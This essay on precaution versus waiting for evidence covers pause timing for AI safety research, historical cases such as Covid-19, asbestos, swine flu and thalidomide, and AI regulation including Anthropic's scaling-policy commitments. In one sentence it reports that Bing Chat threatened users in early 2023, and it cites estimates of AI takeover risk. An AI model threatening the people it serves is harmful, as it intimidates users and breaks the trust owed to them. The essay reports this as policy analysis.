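If safety research achieves nothing, delay can make things worse, because a slower company spends more months running each dangerous system. Under that assumption, a rule in Gan's scenario that limits the share of computing power for capability research, and so stretches development from 18 to 30 months, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

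Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions about when to pause. In Gan's basic scenario, a year-long pause for safety research works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A late pause can raise the risk, because the systems are by then dangerous to keep running. Bostrom's model favors a late pause, because in it the finished system is both safe and most useful to study. If Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best pause starts after about nine months. Gan and Bostrom therefore disagree mostly about whether researchers can safely keep an advanced system while they study it, and how much more they would learn from it than from earlier systems.

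None of these figures comes from measurements of safety research. Gan took the main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year that a rival would need to catch up, from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI. The group also judged that capping each company's risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treated the cap as a year-long pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction, so the productivity figure also rests on a judgment.

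Others put the danger much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and median estimates of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. A lower starting risk would not change how productive safety research has to be, because Gan lowers the monthly limit in proportion.

Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety research, that takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, the regulator has to accept either more risk or a longer delay.

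## What happened when people waited and when they acted early

A government can act early or wait, and the danger can be real or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives examples of each.

| | The danger was real | The danger was absent or never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| People acted early | Thalidomide in the United States | Swine flu in the United States, food irradiation |
| People waited | Covid-19 in the United Kingdom, asbestos | Coffee as a suspected cause of pancreatic cancer |

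Examples of the last group are the hardest to find, because few people write about false alarms that regulators ignored.

### Covid-19 in the United Kingdom

In early 2020, all four UK governments knew that the new coronavirus could infect up to 80 percent of the population in a reasonable worst case. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement on the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*.

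Some of the delay came from waiting for better evidence. On February 11, researchers at Imperial College London published an estimate of the share of infected people who would die. The government's modeling committee reported estimates only after March 1, because it wanted comparable figures from several independent groups. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a modeler who criticized this delay estimated that infections were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, infections more than triple in a week unless people change their behavior.

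By March 13 it was clear there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. On March 16 the government advised people to keep their distance and asked households where someone had symptoms to stay at home. It imposed a compulsory lockdown on March 23. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July 1.

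Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, built the model behind this figure. They fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients and test results, then used it to simulate the first wave with different dates.

| Timing | Estimated deaths in England by July 1 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
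| Actual dates | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A second week of delay would have caused far more deaths than the first, because infections were growing exponentially. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier.

Delay probably also made the intervention more expensive by lengthening the lockdown. According to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by June 1 and could have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The worked example leaves out this disadvantage of waiting, because its intervention costs 1 unit whenever the government begins.

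#### Criticism of the estimate

In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the Inquiry had overstated its confidence by writing that modeling had "established" the reduction in deaths. The regulator also confirmed that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for all the measures, not just the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry replied that "established" was too definitive, but that its conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence it had received.

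Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, make a more basic objection. Knock and colleagues let the trend in transmission change on only 12 dates, which they chose to match government announcements and measures. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a flexible curve and corrected some of its timings. They found that infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown, and concluded that the original model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under different lockdown dates.

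Wood and Wit's result, if right, weakens the case for an earlier lockdown but may not weaken the case for earlier action. It suggests that the milder steps taken before March 23 did more than Knock and colleagues thought, and the government could have taken those steps sooner too. The Inquiry concluded that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It is therefore more certain that the government acted too late than that the delay caused 23,000 deaths.

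In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) also question whether the response as a whole was worth its cost. They assume it saved at most 3 million years of life and cost at least £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output, which is more than £300,000 per year of life saved. The usual limit for approving a new drug in the UK is about £30,000. This comparison matters for deciding how much to do, but it doesn't show that starting later was cheaper. If an earlier start would have halved the length of the lockdown, it would also have lowered the cost per year of life saved.

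The Inquiry also describes how the four governments gambled by relying heavily on vaccines when the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021. This turned out better, although more than 30,000 people died with Covid-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The Inquiry concluded that the results would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

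### Asbestos

Controls on asbestos came decades late. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1930 two government investigators published a study of 363 asbestos workers, about a quarter of whom had scarred lungs. Britain then introduced rules on dust, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing industry, not the many people who installed asbestos in ships and buildings.

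Researchers established a link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1955 and a link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, in 1960. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999, about a century after Deane's warning. The edie article *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported that the consequences include hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma.

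Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after a person breathes in asbestos fibers. Much of the harm was therefore under way before anyone could see it, as in Liski and Salanié's model of delayed catastrophes. More than 2,000 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma in Britain two decades after the final ban.

Missing evidence explains only part of the delay. By 1930 the government had good evidence of lung disease, though not yet of cancer. It could have protected far more workers without banning the material, which people valued for preventing fires. In the worked example's terms, the evidence came early, but s, the chance that people accept it and act on it, was low.

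Some critics think the eventual rules went too far. The Scientific Alliance, a British campaign group, complained in an article on Cambridge Network's website that householders must treat old ceiling boards with very little asbestos in their coating as if they were as hazardous as the pure fiber.

### Swine flu in the United States

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the cause was a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following it.

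In March, a group of leading experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for the whole country, and later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

Given the information available, this was a reasonable gamble. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss of $3.9 billion, it was worth spending $135 million on it if the chance of an epidemic was above 3.5 percent. If the chance was 10 percent, the vaccine needed to prevent only a little over a third of that loss.

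The epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before reports linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and they suspended the program. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Federal, state and local governments had spent about $124 million on the program, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost another $100 million.

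Hansen and Tickner conclude that, even with hindsight, the decision was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew. The calculation above supports making the vaccine, but the case for injecting it straight away was weaker. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Health officials thought distributing it would then take too long, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks.

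That was a serious objection, but new evidence appeared before the vaccinations began. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Officials reconsidered the program several times but continued it. A government that acts early can still reduce the harm from a false alarm by deciding at each later step whether to continue.

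### Thalidomide in the United States

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, including for morning sickness. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more.

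Early in 1961 Kelsey read a British report of nerve damage in patients, and then asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe during pregnancy. She hadn't suspected birth defects at first. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where the company seeking approval had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trials.

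Withholding the drug for those 14 months did Americans little harm, because they had other sedatives. Requiring evidence also protected them from a danger nobody had yet identified, which a rule that blocked only drugs already proven dangerous could not have done. But much of the evidence came from countries that had allowed the drug. If every country had waited, doctors would have had no affected children to study, and only experiments, such as tests on pregnant animals, could have revealed the danger.

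In 1962 Congress passed a stricter law, which also required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this law had more than halved the number of new drugs and done consumers more harm than good. Critics replied that the number had started falling before the law passed. Kelsey was right about thalidomide, but one success doesn't show whether a policy of withholding drugs benefits patients on average.

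Withholding approval of food irradiation, which can kill dangerous bacteria, was a mistake. The FDA withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found fewer surviving offspring in animals that ate irradiated food. A World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe in 1981, and the FDA began approving more uses in 1983. Hansen and Tickner think the 1968 decision was reasonable but the long reluctance afterward was not. They argue that the reluctance did consumers little harm, since better hygiene can also prevent food poisoning. But the US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs.

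### A forecast that delaying climate policy would be cheap

In *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992) studied a ten-year delay before it could happen. They treated climate policy as a series of decisions that governments would revise as the science improved. From 1992 to 2002, governments would cut emissions either moderately, by saving energy, or aggressively, by also replacing fossil fuels. They would then use what they had learned to choose a long-term policy to keep warming within a limit.

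Starting with moderate emissions cuts need not be expensive in this model, because governments can make deeper cuts later. Aggressive early cuts are better if the climate proves very sensitive to greenhouse gases and the limit on warming is strict. Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt later repeated the comparison in *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*, adding the possibility of sudden climate changes.

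Both options involved action. In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) argued that governments should spend the decade researching cleaner technology, reforming institutions, and giving technical aid to developing countries. They thought this was more important than committing to emission targets.

The forecast depended on learning that was supposed to take ten years but took about thirty. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. It gave the same range in 2001 and 2013. It did not narrow the likely range substantially until 2021, when it estimated 2.5 to 4 degrees.

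The forecast also assumed that governments would respond to what they learned. Instead, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by well over half since 1992, even though governments agreed in 2015 to keep warming well below 2 degrees. The IPCC's 2001 *Working Group III* report quotes a 1997 warning by the energy researcher Michael Grubb that after a couple of decades of delay, it might be too late to stabilize carbon dioxide at 400 parts per million. The concentration passed that level in about 2015 and is still rising.

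Waiting did have one of the advantages that Lempert and Hammitt hoped for, because clean technology became much cheaper. The cost of solar power fell by about 85 percent between 2010 and 2019. But it fell partly because Germany, China and other countries had paid to install solar panels while they were still expensive. Governments that waited benefited from other countries' experience, as the United States did with thalidomide.

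None of this refutes the 1992 calculation, which covered a single ten-year delay followed by a well-informed decision. But even if one such delay costs little, the total cost can become very high if each new government delays again.

### How many alarms were false?

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The agency asked the first volume's contributors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time. It also looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none it considered strong enough to include. *Late lessons II Chapter 1 Introduction* acknowledges that the first volume lacked false alarms and notes that most of the agency's cases were dangers that people had failed to act on.

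Hansen and Tickner's chapter was meant to fill the gap. They collected 88 alleged cases of overregulation, most of them from a few books by critics of health scares and environmental rules. Using the definition in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), they counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and scientists were later at least 67 percent confident that the suspected danger did not exist. The table shows how they classified the cases.

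| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators took no action | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation, the artificial sweetener saccharin, and a corn disease that led the US government to encourage too much planting in 1971. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that people worry about them too much.

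The count is a good answer to the critics' lists, which included acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as false alarms. It doesn't show how often precaution is mistaken, because the 88 cases aren't a random sample of all precautionary decisions. Critics may have missed some unnecessary rules, and nobody can list the useful products that companies abandoned because they expected a ban.

The Scientific Alliance also objected to the definition, complaining that the 67 percent threshold depends on the reviewers' own judgment and that they had classed genetically modified crops as undecided. It wrongly said that they had also classed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine scare as undecided, when they had classed it as one on which regulators took no action. Its objection to the political tone of the report's preface is no reason to doubt the count. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might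 classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that people could check.

The threshold for calling a case a false alarm tends to produce a low count. A regulator may restrict a product on weak evidence, but the case counts as a false alarm only when there is strong evidence that the product is safe, which is hard to get. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. The 32 undecided cases may therefore include many more false alarms.

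A real risk also doesn't always justify the rule a government adopts. The pesticide DDT is on the list as a real risk, but it also kills mosquitoes that spread malaria, so in some places a ban could cause more deaths than it prevents. To show that regulators were right to act, a reviewer would have to compare the harm the rule prevented with the harm and expense it caused.

### Why past cases can't give an average

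The worked example shows how studying only disasters can mislead. In both versions, a historian who did so would find that people had waited and regretted it, even though waiting was the better policy in the long-horizon version.

Successful precautions are also hard to recognize. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. We would expect that result if the repairs had prevented serious failures, but also if the danger had been small to begin with. According to edie, the European Environment Agency considered the case as a possible false alarm for later study.

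In *Ecosystems and managing the dynamics of change*, McGlade and van den Hove compare two cod fisheries where governments made different choices. When cod collapsed in the Barents Sea, Norway stopped the fishing and paid for more research. Three years later, the spawning stock was larger than it had been in 25 years. In Canada, government scientists insisted there was no proof that fishing harmed the spawning stock, and the cod off Newfoundland collapsed. The comparison is better evidence than either case alone, but the two seas also differed in temperature and food supply. People may also remember this comparison because the results were so different.

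A fairer study would begin with warnings instead of disasters. For example, researchers could take every warning a regulator received in a given year, record what it decided, and follow all the cases for decades, including the uneventful ones. That would give a rough average for risks of the same kind.

The historical record is a poor guide to a sudden catastrophe. Asbestos and most of the European Environment Agency's other cases involve harm that built up over many years, so harm to the first victims provided evidence that could have protected later ones. In the worked example, all the harm comes at once. The record also cannot include a case in which waiting led to human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such a case is not evidence that waiting is safe.

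## Policies between full intervention and doing nothing

In 1976, American health officials could have stockpiled the swine flu vaccine and waited for a clearer sign of an epidemic, instead of doing nothing or vaccinating 40 million people. Most governments facing an uncertain danger have similar choices. They can gather evidence faster, make people more likely to accept it, prepare a faster response, or take a first step they can change later.

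The table shows how much one policy of each kind would save in the worked example, before counting what the policy itself costs.

| What changes | Possible policy | Saving (short horizon) | Saving (long horizon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes twice as fast | Compulsory safety testing | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| The chance that people accept the evidence rises from 50 to 90 percent | Agreeing in advance what a test result means | 0.65 | 1.87 |
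| A response works at once instead of after a year | Emergency powers passed in advance | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| The government can replace a weak early measure when evidence arrives | A law with a review clause | 0.80 | 2.29 |

The government is waiting in the first three rows, while in the last it has already paid 1 unit for a measure that averts half the harm. The four savings are similar over a short horizon, but over a long one, speed matters much less than whether people accept the evidence and whether the government is still free to act on it.

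When full intervention costs only 1 unit and the horizon is short, it is better than waiting for faster evidence, which would still cost 2.55 units. Faster evidence is more useful when full intervention is expensive. If intervening cost 4 units, waiting would cost slightly less, at 3.47, and doubling the speed of the evidence would cut that to 2.70.

### How much evidence a measure needs

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), a Lancaster University working paper, uses signal detection theory to decide when a regulator should stop a technology, allow it, or wait. Suppose scientists give each technology a danger score. Dangerous technologies score higher on average, but the scores also vary by chance. The regulator restricts every technology that scores above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff restricts more of the dangerous technologies but also more of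 the harmless ones.

At the best cutoff, the score is more likely to come from a dangerous technology than from a harmless one by a factor of

(chance of harmless × cost of wrongly restricting) / (chance of dangerous × cost of wrongly allowing).

The loss from each mistake is how much worse it is than the right choice. In the worked example, that loss is 1 for wrongly restricting a technology and 49 for wrongly allowing one, so the ratio is (0.9 × 1)/(0.1 × 49), or about 0.18. The regulator should therefore restrict a technology even when its score is somewhat more typical of harmless ones.

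The result also depends on the quality of the science, measured by d′, the gap in standard deviations between the average scores of dangerous and harmless technologies. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff is d′/2 + ln(ratio)/d′ standard deviations above the harmless average. The table applies this formula to the worked example.

| Quality of the science (d′) | Harmless technologies restricted | Dangerous technologies restricted |
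|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Practically all | Practically all |
| 1 | 88% | 99% |
| 2 | 44% | 97% |

When d′ is 0.2, no realistic score would change the decision, so the regulator should restrict the technology without waiting for one. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If the ratio were very high instead, no realistic score would justify a restriction, and the light would be green. In between, the evidence could lead to either decision, and the light is amber, meaning "wait-and-monitor".

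Weak science is therefore a poor reason to wait. If scientists can't distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones at all (d′ = 0), the regulator should restrict when the ratio is below 1 and allow when it is above 1. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarization. People who distrust the science act as if d′ were zero, so even a small disagreement about the costs can lead one group to favor restricting a technology and another to favor allowing it.

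The basic model leaves out time. Both versions of the worked example have a ratio of 0.18, so they get the same light, although the government should act in one and wait in the other. Kaivanto suggests including the value of later information in the costs. That would help, but the regulator would also need to estimate how likely the information is to come before the harm.

The model is more useful for comparing measures. The harm done by wrongly restricting a technology depends on the restriction, so different measures need different amounts of evidence, and a ban needs more than a registration requirement.

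Regulatory sandboxes are a practical version of the amber light and work like the small trial described earlier. A regulator lets a company test a product under supervision, on a small scale and usually for about six months. Kaivanto counts 142 active sandboxes around the world, including a British one for AI medical devices. Kaivanto doubts they can work for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model and estimate how much harm each mistake would do. Even for simpler products, interest groups are likely to dispute the estimates.

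### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence about AI favors the companies that regulation would affect, because those companies produce or fund much of that evidence. They cite a finding that most academic computer scientists had worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Their example of selective disclosure is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because opponents could use the documents in court.

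Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would help to supply the missing evidence.

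"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about the risks of AI, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and the United Kingdom and the United States one each. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

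The distinction is a good answer to people who oppose a reporting law because the danger is unproven, but it doesn't make every such law worthwhile. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, since at worst some companies would fill out unnecessary forms. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which take up the time of people with scarce skills.

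Well-meant requirements can misdirect safety work. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes how Anthropic, the AI company where he works, tried to meet a security standard it had set for itself. The effort increased the company's capacity for security work but concentrated on preventing theft of the models. Karnofsky worries that this focus may have displaced many small, ordinary improvements.

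More testing may also fail to settle the question. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic (2026), the results remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Process rules can also outlive their usefulness. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that a company can revise a voluntary policy whenever it learns something, while every change to a law means another political battle. Taking powers away from an agency is hard too. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in the company. He suggests laws that require outside audits but leave the details to companies, and government institutes that start with few powers and gain more if they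 earn trust. An institute that already has expert staff could respond faster in an emergency than one that has to hire them first.

Casper and colleagues reply to a related worry, that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They say this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers, and evidence is meant to inform their decisions. That answers companies that fear disclosure, but a useless form could still stay in place because nobody gets around to abolishing it, and a review date would help with that.

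A skeptic's essay, *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, recommends spending at most a few million dollars at first on academic research into whether AGI would be dangerous, and more if evidence of danger accumulates. It compares this to asteroid defense, where the largest project is a telescope to look for threats. It also argues that money will achieve more once people know how AGI would work. Its analogy is that nobody in the 1890s could have done much to prevent accidental nuclear explosions.

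This is reasonable if AGI is decades away and its dangers will become clear well before they do any harm. But academics can't study what companies keep private. The essay also doesn't specify what evidence would justify increasing the funding, so people who doubt the danger can always ask for more evidence.

### Promises to act on a stated sign

A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to respond in a stated way if a sign chosen in advance appears, as with the AI alarm suggested earlier. For example, a company might promise not to release any model that could help amateurs make biological weapons until it has stronger safeguards. The company then knows which safeguards to start building.

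The warning sign has to appear early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported for the length of tasks that AI can complete. If a company tests for it every six months and needs another six months to build the safeguards, the ability could grow tenfold between the last reassuring test and the day the safeguards are ready. The company would then have to set the trigger at about a tenth of the dangerous level. Earlier triggers cause more false alarms, so it makes sense to attach cheaper responses to the earliest triggers.

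Someone also has to check whether a model has reached the trigger. A company that tests its own model has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't, and an outside tester needs enough access to find out. Tests can also miss an ability, so a model may pass the trigger without anyone noticing or acting.

One protection is to put the burden of proof on the company. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2024 version stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required the company to show that each model was far enough below the threshold for stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show this for biological and chemical weapons, so it introduced the stronger safeguards without proof that the threshold had been passed. This approach makes a dangerous model less likely to be released without adequate safeguards, but the company may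 pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

Finally, someone has to keep the promise even when doing so becomes difficult. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model had this problem with a tax it would later have no reason to collect. In the long-horizon version of the worked example, waiting is better than acting now only if people are at least 86 percent likely to act on the evidence. A government that waits because of a promise should therefore be at least that confident that someone will keep it.

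### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind for advanced AI in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic committed to pausing the development and release of new models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It removed that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it could not show whether the biological risk from its models was low or high. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argues in the new policy that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace of development.

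Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason that is less flattering to the company. Declaring that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, at great cost, and he saw little public benefit in that. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. This pressure is a serious problem for any promise of this kind, because outsiders should have less trust in a company's own tests when it has more to lose from a bad result.

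Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish goals for its safety work and a risk report every three to six months. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay them if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it has not yet matched their precautions. The chief executive and another senior official normally approve the reports. Outside review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

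In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, but thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, which will make later promises harder to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company. In the forum's discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

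Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They think it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise that nobody would keep. But they acknowledge that the change gave up something useful, because a pause would have been a convincing signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and a report that admits to high risk while defending a release will attract less attention. The company also still largely evaluates its own work.

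Anthropic may have been right to drop the commitment and still deserve blame for letting people believe it was firm, as Habryka believes. A government that had put off regulation in 2023 because Anthropic had promised to pause would have lost that protection within two and a half years, before the promise was tested.

The less demanding promises have a better record. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have built its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse without the old policy. Under the new system, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in those safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it had published the goal and a deadline beforehand.

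In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost, but it is too early to tell whether this pause will qualify. The pause is also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release, and it is voluntary, so the company can end it.

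### How good an early step must be

An early step that works only partly can still be better than waiting. Suppose the government in the short-horizon version has no fully effective measure yet but will have one by the time evidence arrives. It can spend 1 unit now on a measure that averts a share e of the harm.

If the government can never improve the measure, its expected cost is 1 + 5(1 − e), where e is the share of the harm it averts. Waiting costs 3.37, so the measure has to avert more than about 53 percent of the harm to cost less than waiting.

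If the government can instead replace it with the fully effective measure for a second payment of 1 when evidence arrives, the expected cost is

1 + 0.1 × [1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 50(1 − e)].

This is below 3.37 when e is more than 30 percent. The government pays twice if the evidence comes in time, but the early measure only has to protect people until then. The next table gives the share of the harm that cheaper measures would have to avert.

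| Cost of the early measure | Short horizon, permanent | Short horizon, replaceable | Long horizon, permanent | Long horizon, replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 30% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 0.2 | 37% | 6% | 97% | 84% |
| 0 | 33% | Any | 93% | Any |

Even a free measure can do more harm than good if it prevents the government from adopting a better one later. A weak law could have this effect if legislators decided that they had dealt with the problem and moved on. With a long horizon, a free measure would have to avert 93 percent of the harm to make up for blocking a better one. In the short-horizon version, a measure that costs 1 unit would have to avert 44 percent of the harm if the government had an even chance of being able to replace it.

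These figures suggest that people negotiating an early law should pay as much attention to how easily their successors can change it as to how strict it is, which is often their focus. They should also consider how the law affects the evidence, which the calculation holds constant. A law that requires testing can be worthwhile even if it directly averts less harm, because it produces evidence, while one that stops people from learning through use has to avert more harm to be worthwhile.

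### When a wait should end

A government that waits for conclusive evidence may never get it. Nine months after Anthropic introduced its safeguards against biological weapons, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. A company that waited for proof would have had no such safeguards during that time. A plan to wait should therefore specify what to do if the evidence is still unclear by a set date.

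Without a date, short delays can add up, as they did with climate policy. Suppose that in the long-horizon version, the only source of evidence is a study that will take four years. Waiting four years has an expected loss of about 0.24 units, which is easy to justify if the study will then settle the question. But if the researchers keep postponing their results and five governments in a row each wait four years, a dangerous technology has a 22 percent chance of causing the harm during that time. The expected loss is then about 1.1 units, more than the loss from intervening at the start.

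A deadline makes it harder to ignore such a failure. If the study is late, then before agreeing to wait again, the next government should lower its estimate of how fast evidence will come and check whether intervening has meanwhile become slower or more expensive.

If a technology is growing unpredictably, a government could agree to decide again when the technology reaches a certain number of users or level of ability, rather than on a set date. A wait can also end with a decision to leave the technology alone. In the short-horizon version, about 1.7 years without signs of danger would lower the chance of danger to the break-even figure of 3 percent.

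Legislators also have to choose what happens if they miss the deadline. They can extend the wait by neglecting the issue if the deadline only calls for a review, but not if a temporary restriction takes effect unless they vote against it.
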